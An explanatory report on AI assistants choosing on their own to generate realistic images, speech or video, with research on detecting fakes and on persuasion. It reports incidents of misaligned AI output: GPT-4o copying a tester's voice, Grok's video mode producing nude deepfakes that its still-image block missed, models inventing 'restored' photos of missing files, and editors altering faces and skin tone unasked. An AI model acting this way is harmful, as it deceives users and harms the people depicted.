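# When an AI assistant should choose on its own to generate realistic images, voices or video

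## What does it mean for an assistant to choose realistic media on its own?

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a system that answers people or acts for them, whether in a chat window, by voice, or as an agent that carries out tasks in other software. Early versions replied in text. Depending on the product, current ones can also reply with a diagram, a drawing, a lifelike photograph, synthetic speech or a video clip, and can combine several of these in one reply. Researchers usually call the form a reply takes its "modality", though "output format" is a plainer term for the same thing.

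Realistic media are generated images, audio or video that a person could take for a recording of something real. The wording of a request is a poor guide to whether the result will be realistic in this sense. Google's *Nano Banana image generation*, a guide for software developers, includes two sample prompts that illustrate this. One is for a miniature cartoon scene of London with "realistic" materials and lifelike lighting, which nobody would take for a photograph. The other is for a garden seen from a similar tilted angle, described as "a captured photo that just happened to be perfectly isometric", and a viewer could well believe that garden was real. Synthetic speech is realistic if a listener without context would assume a person was talking. Realistic media that falsely appear to show a real person, place or event are usually called deepfakes.

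People often ask for realistic media outright, but an assistant can also produce it when the user asked for neither that format nor realism. This is called "unrequested generation".

### Two ways an image gets into a reply

Some models produce several formats themselves. Google's Gemini models, for example, have built-in image generation, which Google calls "Nano Banana". These models reply with a sequence of parts, each containing either text or image data, and the developer's program displays them in order. By default, a reply may include both. Google's developer guide *Generate & edit images using Gemini (aka "Nano Banana")* gives the example of a single request that produces an illustrated paella recipe, with pictures of the dish in progress between the written steps.

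That guide also warns that image generation "may not always trigger". An ambiguous prompt may get a text-only reply with the code NO_IMAGE, which tells the developer's program that no image was generated. Google suggests asking for images explicitly. So when a prompt is ambiguous, the format of the reply depends on the model's own tendencies.

In the other arrangement, a text model handles the conversation and, when a picture is called for, makes a tool call, which is an instruction to another program, in this case an image generator. OpenAI offers developers this route, but its *Image generation* explains that they can also send a prompt straight to an image model, which is the better option for producing a single picture from a single prompt. The developer has then already chosen an image over text, so a model makes that choice only if it is handling the conversation and can call the generator.

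OpenAI's word "decide" means that the model's output either contains a tool call or does not. It needn't imply anything like deliberation.

### One call, step by step

In the sample in OpenAI's documentation of its image tool, a developer's program sends a request containing the user's words, "Generate an image of gray tabby cat hugging an otter with an orange scarf". The request specifies gpt-6-astra as the main model, which runs the conversation, and lists the tools that model may use. Here that is the image tool, set to use the generator gpt-image-2.5-sunburst.

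Listing the tool in the request only makes it available, and the main model "can decide when and how to generate images as part of the conversation". In the cat and otter example, the decision is trivial because the user asked for an image. If the user had instead asked what otters eat, the model would have to decide whether to add a picture to its written answer.

If the model does call the tool, it first automatically rewrites the user's prompt "for improved performance". The developer can read the new wording in the finished call's revised_prompt field. In OpenAI's sample, the revised prompt describes a gray tabby cat hugging an otter, specifies that the otter is wearing the scarf, and adds that both animals are "cute and friendly, depicted in a warm, heartwarming style".

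In that rewrite, the main model settled who was wearing the scarf, which the original sentence had left ambiguous. It also added a style, though the user hadn't specified one. The added style is harmless and rather vague, but the model could as easily have added "watercolour" or "photograph, natural light", and the generator would have received either phrase as if the user had asked for it.

Next the image model renders the picture. Unless the developer has fixed the size, quality and background, these can be set to "auto", which lets the model choose. Quality here means how finely the picture is rendered, so a cartoon can have high quality and a rough image can still pass for a photo. Higher quality also costs more. For a square picture on the older GPT Image 2, OpenAI puts the cost at $0.006 at low quality and $0.211 at high.

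OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the company's current image system, describes three safety checks. A language model checks the request before it reaches the generator, a monitor examines the input text and images, and the same monitor examines the finished picture. All three look for violations of OpenAI's content policy, so an innocuous photograph that the user didn't want would presumably pass.

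The developer's program then receives an identifier, a status, the revised prompt and the image encoded as text. The developer decides whether the user sees the revised prompt.

### Whether to generate, and how realistic

The phrase "when and how" covers both whether to produce an image at all and how realistic it should look, two choices that are easy to confuse. In the sample code in OpenAI's guide, a first picture of a cat and an otter is followed by the user message "Now make it look realistic", and the program saves the second picture under a different file name. The example doesn't establish how the first picture looked, but it shows that a user can ask for realism separately, after deciding to have a picture.

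The presence or absence of a tool call (or, in a model like Gemini, of an image in the reply) shows whether the assistant chose to generate media. Whether that media is realistic can be decided at several points. The user's words may settle it. If they don't, the rewritten prompt may, and if neither specifies a style, the generator uses whatever style its training made most likely. The stated purpose also matters. Google advises developers to explain what an image is for, because the model's understanding of context will influence the output. A picture requested "for a children's party" and one requested "for the estate agent's listing" might well differ in style even though neither request mentions it.

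When a conversation already contains an image, OpenAI's tool can either make a new one or edit the existing one, and by default the model chooses which. An edit tends to keep the look of its source. In Google's guide, a user supplies a photo of a cat and asks for a small wizard hat, and the model matches the style, lighting and perspective of the original. The result is realistic, although the user never used the word "realistic". It is still hard to call the realism unrequested, since someone who asks for a change to a photograph presumably wants a photograph back.

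### Four cases

How much an assistant decides for itself depends on what the user has already settled.

| Case | Example | Who settles whether to generate | Who settles how realistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photo request | "Generate a photorealistic image of a gift basket" | User | User |
| Picture request | The cat and the otter | User | Assistant |
| Open question | "What other color sofas would work in my space?" | Assistant | Assistant |
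| Agent output | An agent prepares an advertisement, a post or a phone call | User or assistant | Often the assistant |

A photo request leaves the assistant little to choose except whether to comply. It matters here mainly as a point of comparison.

When a user asks for a picture without saying what kind, the verb "draw" is only weak evidence that they want a drawing. OpenAI tells developers that image generation works best when the prompt contains terms like "draw" or "edit", and one of its samples begins "Draw a gorgeous image of a river made of white owl feathers". People who have picked up that habit may say "draw" when they mean "make me an image". Since a drawing and a realistic image are different output formats, a lifelike result here still counts as unrequested generation, though it is closer to what the user asked for than a picture in answer to a plain question.

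The sofa example comes from Google's guide, where the user uploads a photo of a furnished room and follows the question with "Can you update the image?", which asks for an edited photo. If the user leaves out that second sentence, the assistant has to choose how to answer. It could list some colours, show a row of swatches, or return a realistic picture of the user's living room with a green sofa in it.

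A format is adequate if it meets the user's need well enough that a richer one would add little. For the sofa, a list of colours may be adequate for someone who wants a quick opinion but not for someone about to spend a month's pay. Several formats can be adequate at once, and the least risky adequate format is the one among them with the lowest expected harm to the user and to other people. Calling a format the least risky adequate one does not imply that an assistant ought to choose it.

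Agent output differs from the rest because people other than the user see or hear it. When an agent writes a social media post for a shop, the owner may have asked only for "a post about the spring sale" and left everything else to the agent. The people who see the picture in the post can't see that request or the revised prompt. A phone call is a stronger example because it requires a voice, and the person who answers hears it before knowing who or what is calling.

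The tools for an assistant to choose realistic media on its own already exist. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* describes how the predecessor of OpenAI's current image model was integrated into Codex, OpenAI's coding environment. Developers can generate mockups and visual assets there in the same workspace they use for slides and browser automation. The predecessor could also search the web before drawing and return up to eight matching images from one prompt, which suits a series of social media posts. So a model can choose even the number of images when the prompt doesn't specify it.

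### Who else can fix the format

Often the assistant has no choice because someone else has already made it. Developers have the most direct control. They can leave the image tool out of a request or force its use with a setting named tool_choice. With Google's models, they can also set which formats a reply may contain, such as images without text. Developers make these choices before the user types anything, and the user may not know about them.

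Users can also ask for a picture through the product's own controls. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), which announced the current image model in September, describes templates such as "Poster" and "Merch", and a feature that turns a rough sketch into a finished image when the user types "@Sketch". Someone who picks a template has asked for a picture as clearly as if they had typed the request. But the template may not specify whether the picture should be realistic, since a poster can be a photograph or a drawing.

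Voice mode is a different sort of control because it sets the format for a whole conversation. A person who turns it on has requested spoken replies from then on, but hasn't specified how human the voice should sound. Usually the company decides that, or the person chooses from a menu of voices.

The model's training underlies these settings and shapes what it does when no one has specified anything. Some developers publish a behaviour specification, a document on how their models should act. The main examples are OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models.

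### What the products can generate in late 2026

Still images are the most widely available realistic format. OpenAI reports that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools, a count that includes every image regardless of how it came about. Images 2.5 is open to all ChatGPT and Codex users, including free users, and OpenAI says in its safety report that the model has "heightened realism" compared with the previous version. OpenAI has also cut the waiting time by up to half, although complex prompts can still take two minutes.

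OpenAI withdrew its video product, Sora, on April 26, 2026, according to a notice added to its *Sora 2 is here* (2025). The Information's *OpenAI’s Plan To Revive Sora* reported that OpenAI was cutting projects that used a lot of server capacity, and noted that Google and Elon Musk's company xAI had continued working on video. Google's *Introducing Gemini Omni* presents Gemini Omni as a model to "create anything from any input", starting with video, with image and audio output to follow. Google put the first version in the Gemini app, so an assistant that people consult for ordinary questions can also make video clips. When the model launched in May, Google had not yet let users edit speech, according to The Next Web's *Google launches Gemini Omni Flash, a conversational video-generation model* (2026). Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* page lists separate models for spoken audio and music,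 along with Veo, which generates video with a soundtrack.

Most of this output carries some mark of its origin. A watermark is a visible or hidden signal in the media itself that identifies it as generated. Google puts a hidden watermark, SynthID, in every image from its Nano Banana models. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file that describes how the file was made, and C2PA is the industry standard for such records. OpenAI puts both a SynthID watermark and a provenance record on its images.

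## What do users expect when they have not named a format?

Most people who type a question into a chat window probably expect text back, because for years text was all an assistant could produce. That expectation is a poor guide to what would help them most. *Generative UI* (Leviathan, Valevski and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant built at Google Research on prompts such as "i want to learn how to do a handstand" and "how to make a Baby Mobile". Neither prompt mentions a picture, but written instructions for a handstand are hard to follow without one. If an assistant waits for a request, only people who know it can draw and think to ask will see the positions.

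Asking "would you like a picture?" delays the answer, and the user may not know whether a picture would help until they have seen it. These are reasonable arguments for letting an assistant reply, without asking, in whichever format is likely to be most useful. They are weaker for realistic media, because most of the evidence concerns pictures, layout or speech in general.

### Learning and access

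*Exploring Student Choice and the Use of Multimodal Generative AI* (Hou, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) is based on three theories from educational psychology. The first, Richard Mayer's theory of multimedia learning, is that people learn best when they use sight and hearing together, for instance by looking at code while listening to an explanation of it. The second, cognitive load theory, is that working memory is limited, so a tool should spare learners effort that doesn't help them learn. The third, situated cognition, is that people should learn in authentic settings, which for these students meant the environment where they write their code.

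None of these theories requires realistic media. A labelled diagram of a knee joint uses the visual channel just as a photograph does, but it leaves out details the learner would have to ignore, so the argument about mental effort, if anything, favours the diagram.

The case for realism is slightly stronger for speech. Hou and colleagues cite earlier research in which a humanlike voice helped learners feel connected to an artificial tutor and reduced their mental effort. But one of the two studies they cite was about how enthusiastic Amazon's Alexa sounded, not whether a listener would mistake the voice for a person's.

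People who can't easily use text have the strongest reason to be given another format, and they may also find it hardest to ask for one in writing. Clear speech helps someone who is blind or struggles to read, even if it doesn't sound human. A picture may help someone who struggles to read, but a blind person can't use it without a description that software can read aloud. Leviathan and colleagues required their assistant to attach such a description to every image it put on a page.

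### Visual answers by default

The assistant in the Google study answers every prompt with a newly written web page, which can contain images, maps, sound or small games. In an early version of the system prompt, the standing instructions that developers give a model, the researchers told it to avoid "walls of text" and to build an interactive application even for questions like "What's the time in Tel Aviv?" Their test prompts included "is 897 prime?", which could be answered with just "no".

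To test whether people liked these pages, Leviathan and colleagues took 100 random prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, and discarded eight. Human raters compared two answers to each prompt and chose the better one or declared a tie. They preferred the generated page to a chatbot's formatted text 82.8% of the time and the formatted text 13.9% of the time. On another 100 prompts, which the researchers chose to represent searches for information, raters preferred the page 90.5% of the time.

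The researchers had prepared the pages in advance, so the raters didn't have to wait for them. In normal use the system often takes a minute or two. Someone who wanted to know the time in Tel Aviv might well have reversed the ranking after waiting a minute for the answer.

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found a similar preference in *Generative Interfaces for Language Models*. They tested their own system on 100 prompts written by the model Claude 3.7, using 428 paid annotators. Three annotators judged each comparison, and the majority preferred the generated interface to Claude 3.7's text answers in 84% of comparisons and to those of OpenAI's GPT-4o in 69%.

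For this comparison, the researchers had to strip extra material from some of Claude's answers, because Claude had added an "artifact" (a separate document, program or graphic displayed beside the chat) to 26% of its replies to the plain prompts. So by 2025 a widely used assistant was already going beyond chat text when answering a varied set of questions, although few of the additions were probably realistic media.

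### Is it the pictures that people like?

Neither study isolates the effect of pictures, let alone realistic ones. Leviathan and colleagues tested shorter versions of their system prompt, but even the shortest included instructions on how to search for and generate images.

Their other comparisons suggest that layout explains much of the preference. When raters compared a chatbot's formatted text, with headings and tables, to the same kind of answer without formatting, they preferred the formatted version 81.1% of the time and the unformatted one 1.1% of the time. That gap is about as large as the one between the generated page and formatted text, even though neither version had pictures. Raters were almost evenly split between formatted text and the top Google search result for the same prompt, with 52.2% preferring the website. Many of those websites presumably had photographs, though some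 may not have answered the question well.

Chen and colleagues asked annotators about separate qualities as well as overall preference. Annotators favored the generated interface over GPT-4o's text by 80% to 13% on visual appeal, but by only 54% to 38% on how clearly it presented information and 54% to 41% on how efficiently a user could get the task done. An attractive answer may be worth having for its own sake, but these figures are weak evidence that people understood more, and the study didn't test what anyone had learned.

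Preferences also varied by subject. Annotators chose the generated interface in 93.8% of comparisons on data analysis and visualization, but in only 50% on advanced AI and machine learning. The researchers suspect that ordinary written explanation works well for mathematical material. Every annotator was a native English speaker in the United States with at least a bachelor's degree and regular experience of chatbots, so the results provide little evidence about people who have trouble reading.

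Google's system prompt does treat realism separately at one point. The model had to choose whether to generate each image on a page or find one through image search. The researchers preferred generation for generic subjects such as "a happy dog", creative illustrations, and world-famous landmarks. They required retrieval for specific named people and for less famous places and objects. For an obscure subject, such as the streets of a remote city, they warned specifically against generating a realistic image but said an illustration "might be ok".

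This is probably what a user would expect. Someone who types "amelia earhart", another of the test prompts, will assume that a photograph on the resulting page is a photograph of Earhart. But the rule for landmarks seems to depend on whether the model can depict the landmark accurately. A generated picture of the Eiffel Tower may be accurate and still lead a reader to believe it is a real photograph.

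The same difficulty arises with historical subjects. When a user entered "History of time keeping devices", the assistant built a timeline from Egyptian obelisks to atomic clocks and illustrated its entries with what the researchers call "thematic generated imagery". The user had not mentioned pictures. If the images looked like museum photographs, this would be a clear case of generating realistic images unasked, and a reader could easily mistake an invented water clock for a real one.

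### When people choose for themselves

In 2025, Hou and colleagues observed how 16 students who had just completed an introductory programming course chose a format for AI help. Each student had about 15 minutes for each of two short Python problems and could get help from Google AI Studio, either as text or as speech with a live transcript. The students thought aloud while they worked and explained their choices in an interview afterwards.

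When students shared their screen with the assistant, they listened to its answer in 15 of 18 cases while keeping their eyes on the problem. When they sent a screenshot, they chose audio in 5 of 12 cases and read text in the rest. Those who typed or pasted in the problem nearly always read the answer. These numbers partly reflect the product's design, since Google offered screen sharing only in the mode that replied aloud.

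One student liked audio for ideas because "it kind of keeps up with your thought process", but wanted text for syntax, where precision matters. Several valued the transcript because they could reread it or copy code from it. One would listen to answers on the bus, and another pointed out that headphones and speakers can fail. A student who was sharing a screen turned off the sound and read instead.

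The same person may want different formats at different stages of one task, for reasons that aren't in the prompt. For example, an assistant can't tell from "how does the find method work?" whether the user is on a bus, which could affect the format they want.

Some students liked the humanlike quality of the speech, which reminded them of talking to a friend or an instructor. The researchers didn't compare it with a plainer synthetic voice, so it is hard to know how much the realism contributed. One student wanted a push-to-talk button instead of an always-on microphone, which would have made the exchange less like a human conversation. Another grew audibly annoyed at being unable to interrupt.

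### Asking first, or showing what is missing

None of these studies measured whether people want an assistant to ask before it generates something or would be content to be told afterwards. The closest evidence is about control. Hou and colleagues recommend letting students switch formats freely and interrupt a reply. Chen and colleagues found that the generated interface did somewhat worse on short questions (73%) than on detailed ones (80%), and suggest that a simple reply was sometimes enough. One of their annotators found the interface "somewhat complex and unfamiliar" compared with a chatbot.

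An assistant can consult people without asking them a question. *DeckFlow* (Croisdale, Guo and colleagues, 2025) describes a design tool that breaks a request into labelled fields. In its worked example, a woman who wants a picture for her dining room types "Chinese style landscape, with traditional pavilion, soft and diffuse light". The tool fills in fields for style, subject, key elements and lighting, and leaves "Natural Features" empty because she hasn't mentioned any. She notices the gap and adds mountains and water.

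A field for "photograph or drawing" could work in the same way. It would suit someone who came to make a picture better than someone who asked a question and may not want one. Without such a field, a model fills the gaps in a short prompt with whatever was most common in its training data, as Croisdale and colleagues explain.

### Output that nobody asked for

Journalists and developers have documented several cases in which an assistant produced something realistic that the user hadn't requested. In the best-known cases, though, the user had already asked for speech, a picture or a video, and only the content was wrong. A needless photograph in a written answer is less likely to make the news, since the product is usually working as designed. The documented cases are still useful evidence of what people assume they have and haven't agreed to.

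### GPT-4o and the tester's voice

GPT-4o was the model behind ChatGPT's voice mode in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT‑4o System Card* (2024) disclosed that in rare instances during testing, the model had imitated the voice of the person talking to it. In the recording OpenAI published, the model bursts out with "No!" and then continues in a voice similar to the red teamer's, a tester whose job was to look for faults.

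This probably happened because a single neural network processed both the incoming and the outgoing sound. A model of this kind generates output by continuing the sequence it has received, which in a spoken conversation includes the user's voice. One plausible continuation is the user's next turn, and the model could produce that turn in the user's own voice. A text model can make the same mistake, but then the user sees only an odd line of text.

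OpenAI responded by training the model on examples in which the correct reply always used one of a few preset voices, recorded with actors. It also added a classifier, a separate program that monitors the audio as the model generates it and blocks the output if the voice doesn't match the preset. In OpenAI's internal tests, the classifier caught every meaningful deviation, and about 4% of its alarms were false in English and 5% in other languages.

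This was an error of content rather than format, because the tester had chosen to have a spoken conversation. People who agree to hear a synthetic voice haven't thereby agreed to hear a copy of their own.

### Grok's "spicy" setting

In August 2025 Jess Weatherbed, a journalist at the technology site The Verge, tried Grok Imagine, a new image and video tool from Elon Musk's company xAI. It produced a video of the singer Taylor Swift undressing. The headline of The Star's *Elon Musk's AI made fake Taylor Swift nudes* (2025) includes the words "no prompt needed", which is true only in a narrow sense.

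In The Verge's *Grok's 'spicy' video setting instantly made me Taylor Swift nude deepfakes* (2025), Weatherbed reports that she typed "Taylor Swift celebrating Coachella with the boys" and received more than 30 still images, several of which already showed Swift in revealing clothes. She opened one of Swift in a silver skirt and halter top, tapped "make video", selected "Spicy" from a menu of "Custom", "Normal", "Fun" and "Spicy", and confirmed her year of birth. The resulting clip depicted Swift undressing and dancing in a thong.

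Weatherbed had therefore asked for a picture of a real person, a video, and something suggestive, but not for nudity. The menu label did not make clear how far the video would go. With some of the other Swift pictures, the same setting produced only swaying or suggestive gestures.

The still-image generator returned blank squares when she asked it for nude pictures, so the block on nudity covered typed requests for images but did not stop the video function from producing nudity. xAI's own policy prohibited pornographic likenesses of people. Firstpost reported that Clare McGlynn, a law professor who has helped draft a law against pornographic deepfakes, told the BBC that this was "not misogyny by accident, it is by design". Whatever xAI intended, it built a setting for suggestive video and offered it for pictures of real people.

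This was again a problem with the content, since the user chose the format at each step. It also shows why a menu choice should not be treated as consent to everything it might produce.

### Restoring a photo that isn't there

In June 2026, users found that ChatGPT would "restore" a photograph they had never attached. *未上傳檔案也能無中生有怪圖？* (2026), a report from the Taiwanese technology site TechNews, describes the prompt behind many of the examples, an instruction to repair the attached photo without asking questions or requesting another upload. The results were often grotesque or surreal.

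Android Authority's *ChatGPT and Gemini are 'restoring' blank images into creepy, unsettling nightmare-fuel* describes an attempt to reproduce this. ChatGPT correctly replied that there was no attachment, even after the writer insisted there was one, but it invented a scene when the writer uploaded a plain white image. Google's Gemini returned the white image unchanged, but it made up pictures when nothing was attached, including one so disturbing that the site chose not to publish it.

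Android Authority put the behaviour down to an instruction to create an image combined with constraints such as "no questions". That is plausible, since a model trained to follow instructions might produce a picture when told to make one and discouraged from asking questions. ChatGPT later agreed that it should have said there was nothing to restore, but a model's apology is poor evidence of why it did something.

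Of the four cases, this one comes closest to a bad choice of format. The user asked for a photograph, but the only adequate reply was a sentence saying that the file was missing, which wouldn't have broken the rule against questions. However, the people who shared these results knew they hadn't attached anything and were curious to see what would happen. Someone who had forgotten to attach an old family portrait would have had no use for a picture of strangers.

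### Faces that change during an edit

Mischa Anouk Smith, an editor at Marie Claire UK, described a milder experience in the magazine's *AI Edited My Face Without Asking*. Her partner uploaded a photograph of her to an AI platform and asked it to add a dalmatian. The platform added the dog, but it also gave Smith a beaming smile, straight white teeth, higher cheekbones, smoother skin and tidier eyebrows. Her partner hadn't noticed the changes. Smith wrote of the request for a dog that she would "quite like it to stop there".

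This happens because many of these tools generate a new picture based on the old one instead of editing the original. Digital Camera World's *ChatGPT is truly terrible at photo editing* reports that ChatGPT, given a photo of a hand holding a tablet, drew a new hand at a different angle, put a different picture on the screen and turned much of the text into nonsense. When the writer uploaded a selfie and asked for stronger colours, he got a brightly coloured portrait of someone who only resembled him.

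OpenAI has known for some time that editing one part of an image could alter others. In *Introducing 4o image generation*, it promoted the model's consistency with the example of a video game character who keeps the same appearance through repeated changes. But The Express Tribune reported that OpenAI also acknowledged the editing problem and said that faces in uploaded photos might lose their likeness. In *How to preserve images during edits?*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained that the tool couldn't be relied on to "change this one thing and leave everything else alone".

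As with the cat in the wizard hat, the format is clear when people ask for one change to a photo. They also expect everything they haven't mentioned to stay the same.

Seo, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Trustworthy Portrait Editing*, measured how often that expectation fails. They took 84 portraits, one for each combination of seven racial groups, two genders and six age groups. They ran each portrait through three editing models using 20 prompts, such as requests to show the person as a doctor, a cleaner or a wheelchair user. None of the prompts asked for a change of race, gender or skin tone. Of the 5,040 edited portraits, 62–71% had lighter skin than the original, depending on the model. The figure was 72–75% for Black and Indian subjects and 44% for White subjects.

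Those percentages come from two AI models used as judges, and people saw a smaller effect. On a scale where 3 meant no change in skin tone and higher scores meant lighter skin, the AI judges gave a sample of 500 edits average scores of 3.46 to 3.64, depending on the editor. Human annotators gave the same images 3.18 to 3.22, though they also found differences between racial groups in the same direction. The bias is therefore probably real, but the percentages may overstate how much lightening an ordinary viewer would notice.

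As a simple remedy, Seo and colleagues also tried starting each instruction with a description of the person's visible features, such as skin tone, nose and hair, without naming a race. They measured the effect on FLUX.2-dev, the editor that had altered people's apparent race the most. On a five-point scale of racial change, the average score fell by 1.48 points for Black subjects and 1.23 for Indian subjects, but by only 0.06 for White subjects, whose apparent race had rarely changed before. An assistant that already rewrites the user's prompt before passing it to an image generator could add such a description itself, so Smith's partner would not have had to write one when asking for a dalmatian.

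## What harm does realism add?

An assistant can falsely claim in writing that a storm wrecked a pier, or it can generate a lifelike photograph of the wreckage. The harm that realism adds is any harm the photograph causes beyond what the written claim would have caused.

That harm is hard to isolate, because a picture never has quite the same content as a sentence. *Moral and Affective Film Set (MAAFS)*, which presents a collection of film clips for psychology experiments, points out that text leaves readers to imagine the details, while images and video supply them. A picture of the pier has to show how many planks are missing, how high the water is and whether anyone is hurt. If the assistant had only one sentence to work from, it invented all of these details, and a viewer can't tell them from recorded ones.

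Realistic media can do harm by giving people false beliefs, making a claim more persuasive, imitating a real person, or making genuine recordings easier to doubt. The evidence is much better for some of these harms than for others.

### Telling generated media from real

Researchers usually test whether people can spot fakes by showing them a mixture of real and generated items and asking which is which, so someone who guesses will be right about half the time. Kramer, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, made their fakes with an ordinary assistant, ChatGPT. They gave it 96 photographs of real people and asked it to invent a new person for each, keeping the gender, ethnicity, lighting and background the same. ChatGPT passed its descriptions to DALL·E, its image generator at the time. The researchers then adjusted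 the images' colour, contrast and blur to match the photographs.

In this first experiment, 110 people judged 96 faces each and got 43% right, which is worse than guessing. They tended to answer "real photo", and the researchers estimate that participants recognised only about 20% of the generated faces.

Knowing the person barely helped people tell real photographs from fakes. Another 115 people judged pictures of celebrities, mostly Hollywood actors, and were right 52% of the time. The better they knew a face, the more often they accepted a real photograph of it as real, but they were, if anything, slightly worse at spotting fakes. Another 127 people could compare each picture with two labelled photographs of the same celebrity, and they were right 58% of the time.

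In *Human Factors in Detecting AI-Generated Portraits* (Kim and Kim, 2026), by contrast, 1,664 participants judged 20 portraits each and were right 85% of the time. The real portraits came from the same public collection that Kramer and colleagues used in their first experiment, and the generated ones came from ChatGPT-4o and Google's Imagen 3 in July 2025. Many participants said they had looked for a painting-like appearance or odd texture, and those who mentioned texture scored about four percentage points higher, other things being equal. Kramer and colleagues may have removed some of these clues by adjusting contrast and blur.

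Nobody adjusts an assistant's pictures in this way before they appear in a chat, so the 85% is probably the better guide to what a user of those models would have noticed. The figure may well be lower for newer models, and it is an average across ages. Among people using phones, accuracy fell by about 0.6 percentage points with each year of age, so a typical 65-year-old would score about 24 points lower than a typical 25-year-old.

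In UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026), the Australian psychologist Amy Dawel says people think they can spot generated faces because they have played with popular tools such as ChatGPT, but the most advanced face generators are more realistic than those tools. The distorted teeth and badly attached ears that once gave generated faces away have become much rarer.

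Faces may not be the best test, because an assistant that illustrates an answer is more likely to produce a street, a meal or a landscape. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed an online game run by Microsoft, in which about 12,500 players made 287,000 judgements in August 2024. The players were right 62% of the time. They did best with pictures of people and worst with natural and urban landscapes, perhaps because humans are practised at looking at faces. The image generators used in the game are now old, and later evidence suggests the task has become harder. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) cites an experiment by Högemann and colleagues on landscapes, architecture and interiors, in which people recognised far fewer of the images made by more advanced models.

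These averages depend heavily on which pictures the researchers picked. In *Characterizing Photorealism and Artifacts in Diffusion Model-Generated Images* (2025), participants recognised generated images 76% of the time, but the rate for individual images ranged from 32% to 99%. Pavão (2025), in *We are not able to identify AI-generated images*, chose difficult cases, and his 165 users scored 54%. An assistant neither picks its most convincing picture out of hundreds nor withholds one for being too convincing.

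### Moving pictures and voices

*Sure Enough to Share?* (Xue, Qian and colleagues, 2026) uses the videos closest to those an assistant might make for an innocent reason. The researchers generated everyday scenes on health, the environment and entertainment with Sora 2, Veo 3 and Midjourney, and matched each with real footage of the same topic. In November 2025, 973 American adults each watched 18 silent clips and correctly classified 62.5% of them as real or generated. The weakest quarter of participants got 45% right, but had expected to get 59%.

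How a video was made also affects how easily people recognise it as AI-generated. Sarfraz, Karim and Kim (2025), in *Synthetic Realities*, showed 36 silent clips to 87 people with no professional experience of AI or video production. These viewers recognised 79% of the AI clips made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those Veo 3 made from a written prompt. An assistant that adds a video to an answer will often start from a written prompt, usually one it wrote itself.

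For speech, the results depend on whether listeners know that AI might be involved. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) used a commercial service, ElevenLabs, to clone the voices of 220 people from two recordings of each. They played pairs of clips to 304 listeners and asked whether the speaker was the same, without mentioning AI. When a real clip was paired with a clone of the same speaker, listeners said "same person" about 80% of the time. Another 300 listeners heard single clips and knew that some were artificial. They correctly identified 61% of the clones as artificial and 67% of the real voices as real.

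An assistant usually speaks in a preset voice instead of copying someone. *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025) tested both generic synthetic voices and clones, with 50 listeners for each. Listeners took the generic voices for human 41% of the time and the clones 58% of the time. They also rated the generic voices as slightly more trustworthy than human voices, at 58 against 54 on a 100-point scale. ChatGPT's preset voices may be harder to recognise as synthetic than the generic voices in the study, since OpenAI based them on recordings of actors.

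Participants in these experiments knew they were looking or listening for fakes, except for the 304 listeners who compared pairs of voices. People scrolling through their messages aren't checking for fakes, so they probably notice fewer of them. Someone who has just received a picture from an assistant has a better chance of noticing a fake, because they know the assistant can generate pictures.

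### Does a lifelike format change minds?

In *The (Minimal) Persuasive Advantage of Political Video over Text* (2021), Chloe Wittenberg, Ben Tappin and colleagues measured separately whether people believed an event had occurred and whether their attitudes changed. They gave Americans a political message as a video or a written transcript, and compared both groups with people who had seen neither. People who watched the video were more likely to believe the event had occurred than people who read the transcript, but video had only a small advantage in changing attitudes. Wittenberg told MIT News that research on deepfakes first needed to establish how people process video compared with text, because "we still know surprisingly little" about it.

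In *Political Deepfakes Are as Credible as Other Fake Media*, Barari, Lucas and Munger compared deepfake videos they had made with a professional actor to the same misinformation presented as text or audio. According to WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds*, the videos convinced over 40% of a representative American sample that an invented scandal had occurred, but headlines and audio recordings convinced about as many people. The videos also damaged opinions of their target about as much as other fake news did.

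The results vary. In *Seeing Is Believing* (2021), Sundar, Molina and Cho presented three false news stories as video, as text or as a voice reading the text aloud, and people found the video versions more credible. It is hard to know how far this generalises from only three stories. In *How Far Can Political Deepfakes Credibly Deviate* (2025), Hameleers, Van der Meer and Dobber call the evidence on whether deepfakes persuade people scarce.

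In *Deepfake false memories* (2022), Gillian Murphy and Emma Flynn tested whether deepfakes make people more likely to remember events that never happened. They showed participants invented news stories as text alone, text with a photograph or text with a deepfake. Some participants later reported remembering the events, but the deepfakes did not consistently produce more false memories than text alone.

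A picture can influence belief even when it is accurate. In *Nonprobative photographs (or words) inflate truthiness* (2012), Eryn Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities and asked them to judge quickly whether each person was alive. Some names appeared beside a photograph of the celebrity at work, which gave no evidence either way. When people didn't recognise the name, the photograph made them more likely to say the person was alive. Other participants judged whether each celebrity was dead, and the same photographs made them more likely to say yes.

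This suggests that a picture beside an assistant's mistake could make the mistake more believable, even if nothing is wrong with the picture. But in another of Newman's experiments, a few words of irrelevant description had a similar effect. The experiments also didn't compare photographs with drawings, so they can't show that realism was responsible.

### Someone else's face or voice

Realism probably matters most in impersonation. Anyone can write a message under someone else's name, but a clone of that person's voice gives the listener a reason to believe the message is really from them.

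In January 2024, tens of thousands of Democratic voters are thought to have received a phone call in which President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the New Hampshire primary. The same script in a stranger's voice would have had none of Biden's authority. Barrington and colleagues report that a political consultant was behind the call and that a magician made the audio for $150, using a service that cost as little as $5 a month. The authorities took the offence seriously, fining the consultant $6 million and the telephone company that transmitted the calls $1 million, but the fines don't show how many people stayed at home.

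*The Democratization of AI Image Generation* (Kumar, 2025) collects examples in which a generated picture serves as proof. People have used ChatGPT to make restaurant receipts for meals that nobody ate and photographs of car accidents that didn't happen. FinCEN, a US Treasury agency, has documented a rise in identity fraud using deepfakes, including cases in which generated faces passed live verification checks. Nearly all the harm in cases like these comes from the format, because an insurer that wouldn't pay out on the sentence "there is a dent in the bumper" might pay out on a photograph of the dent.

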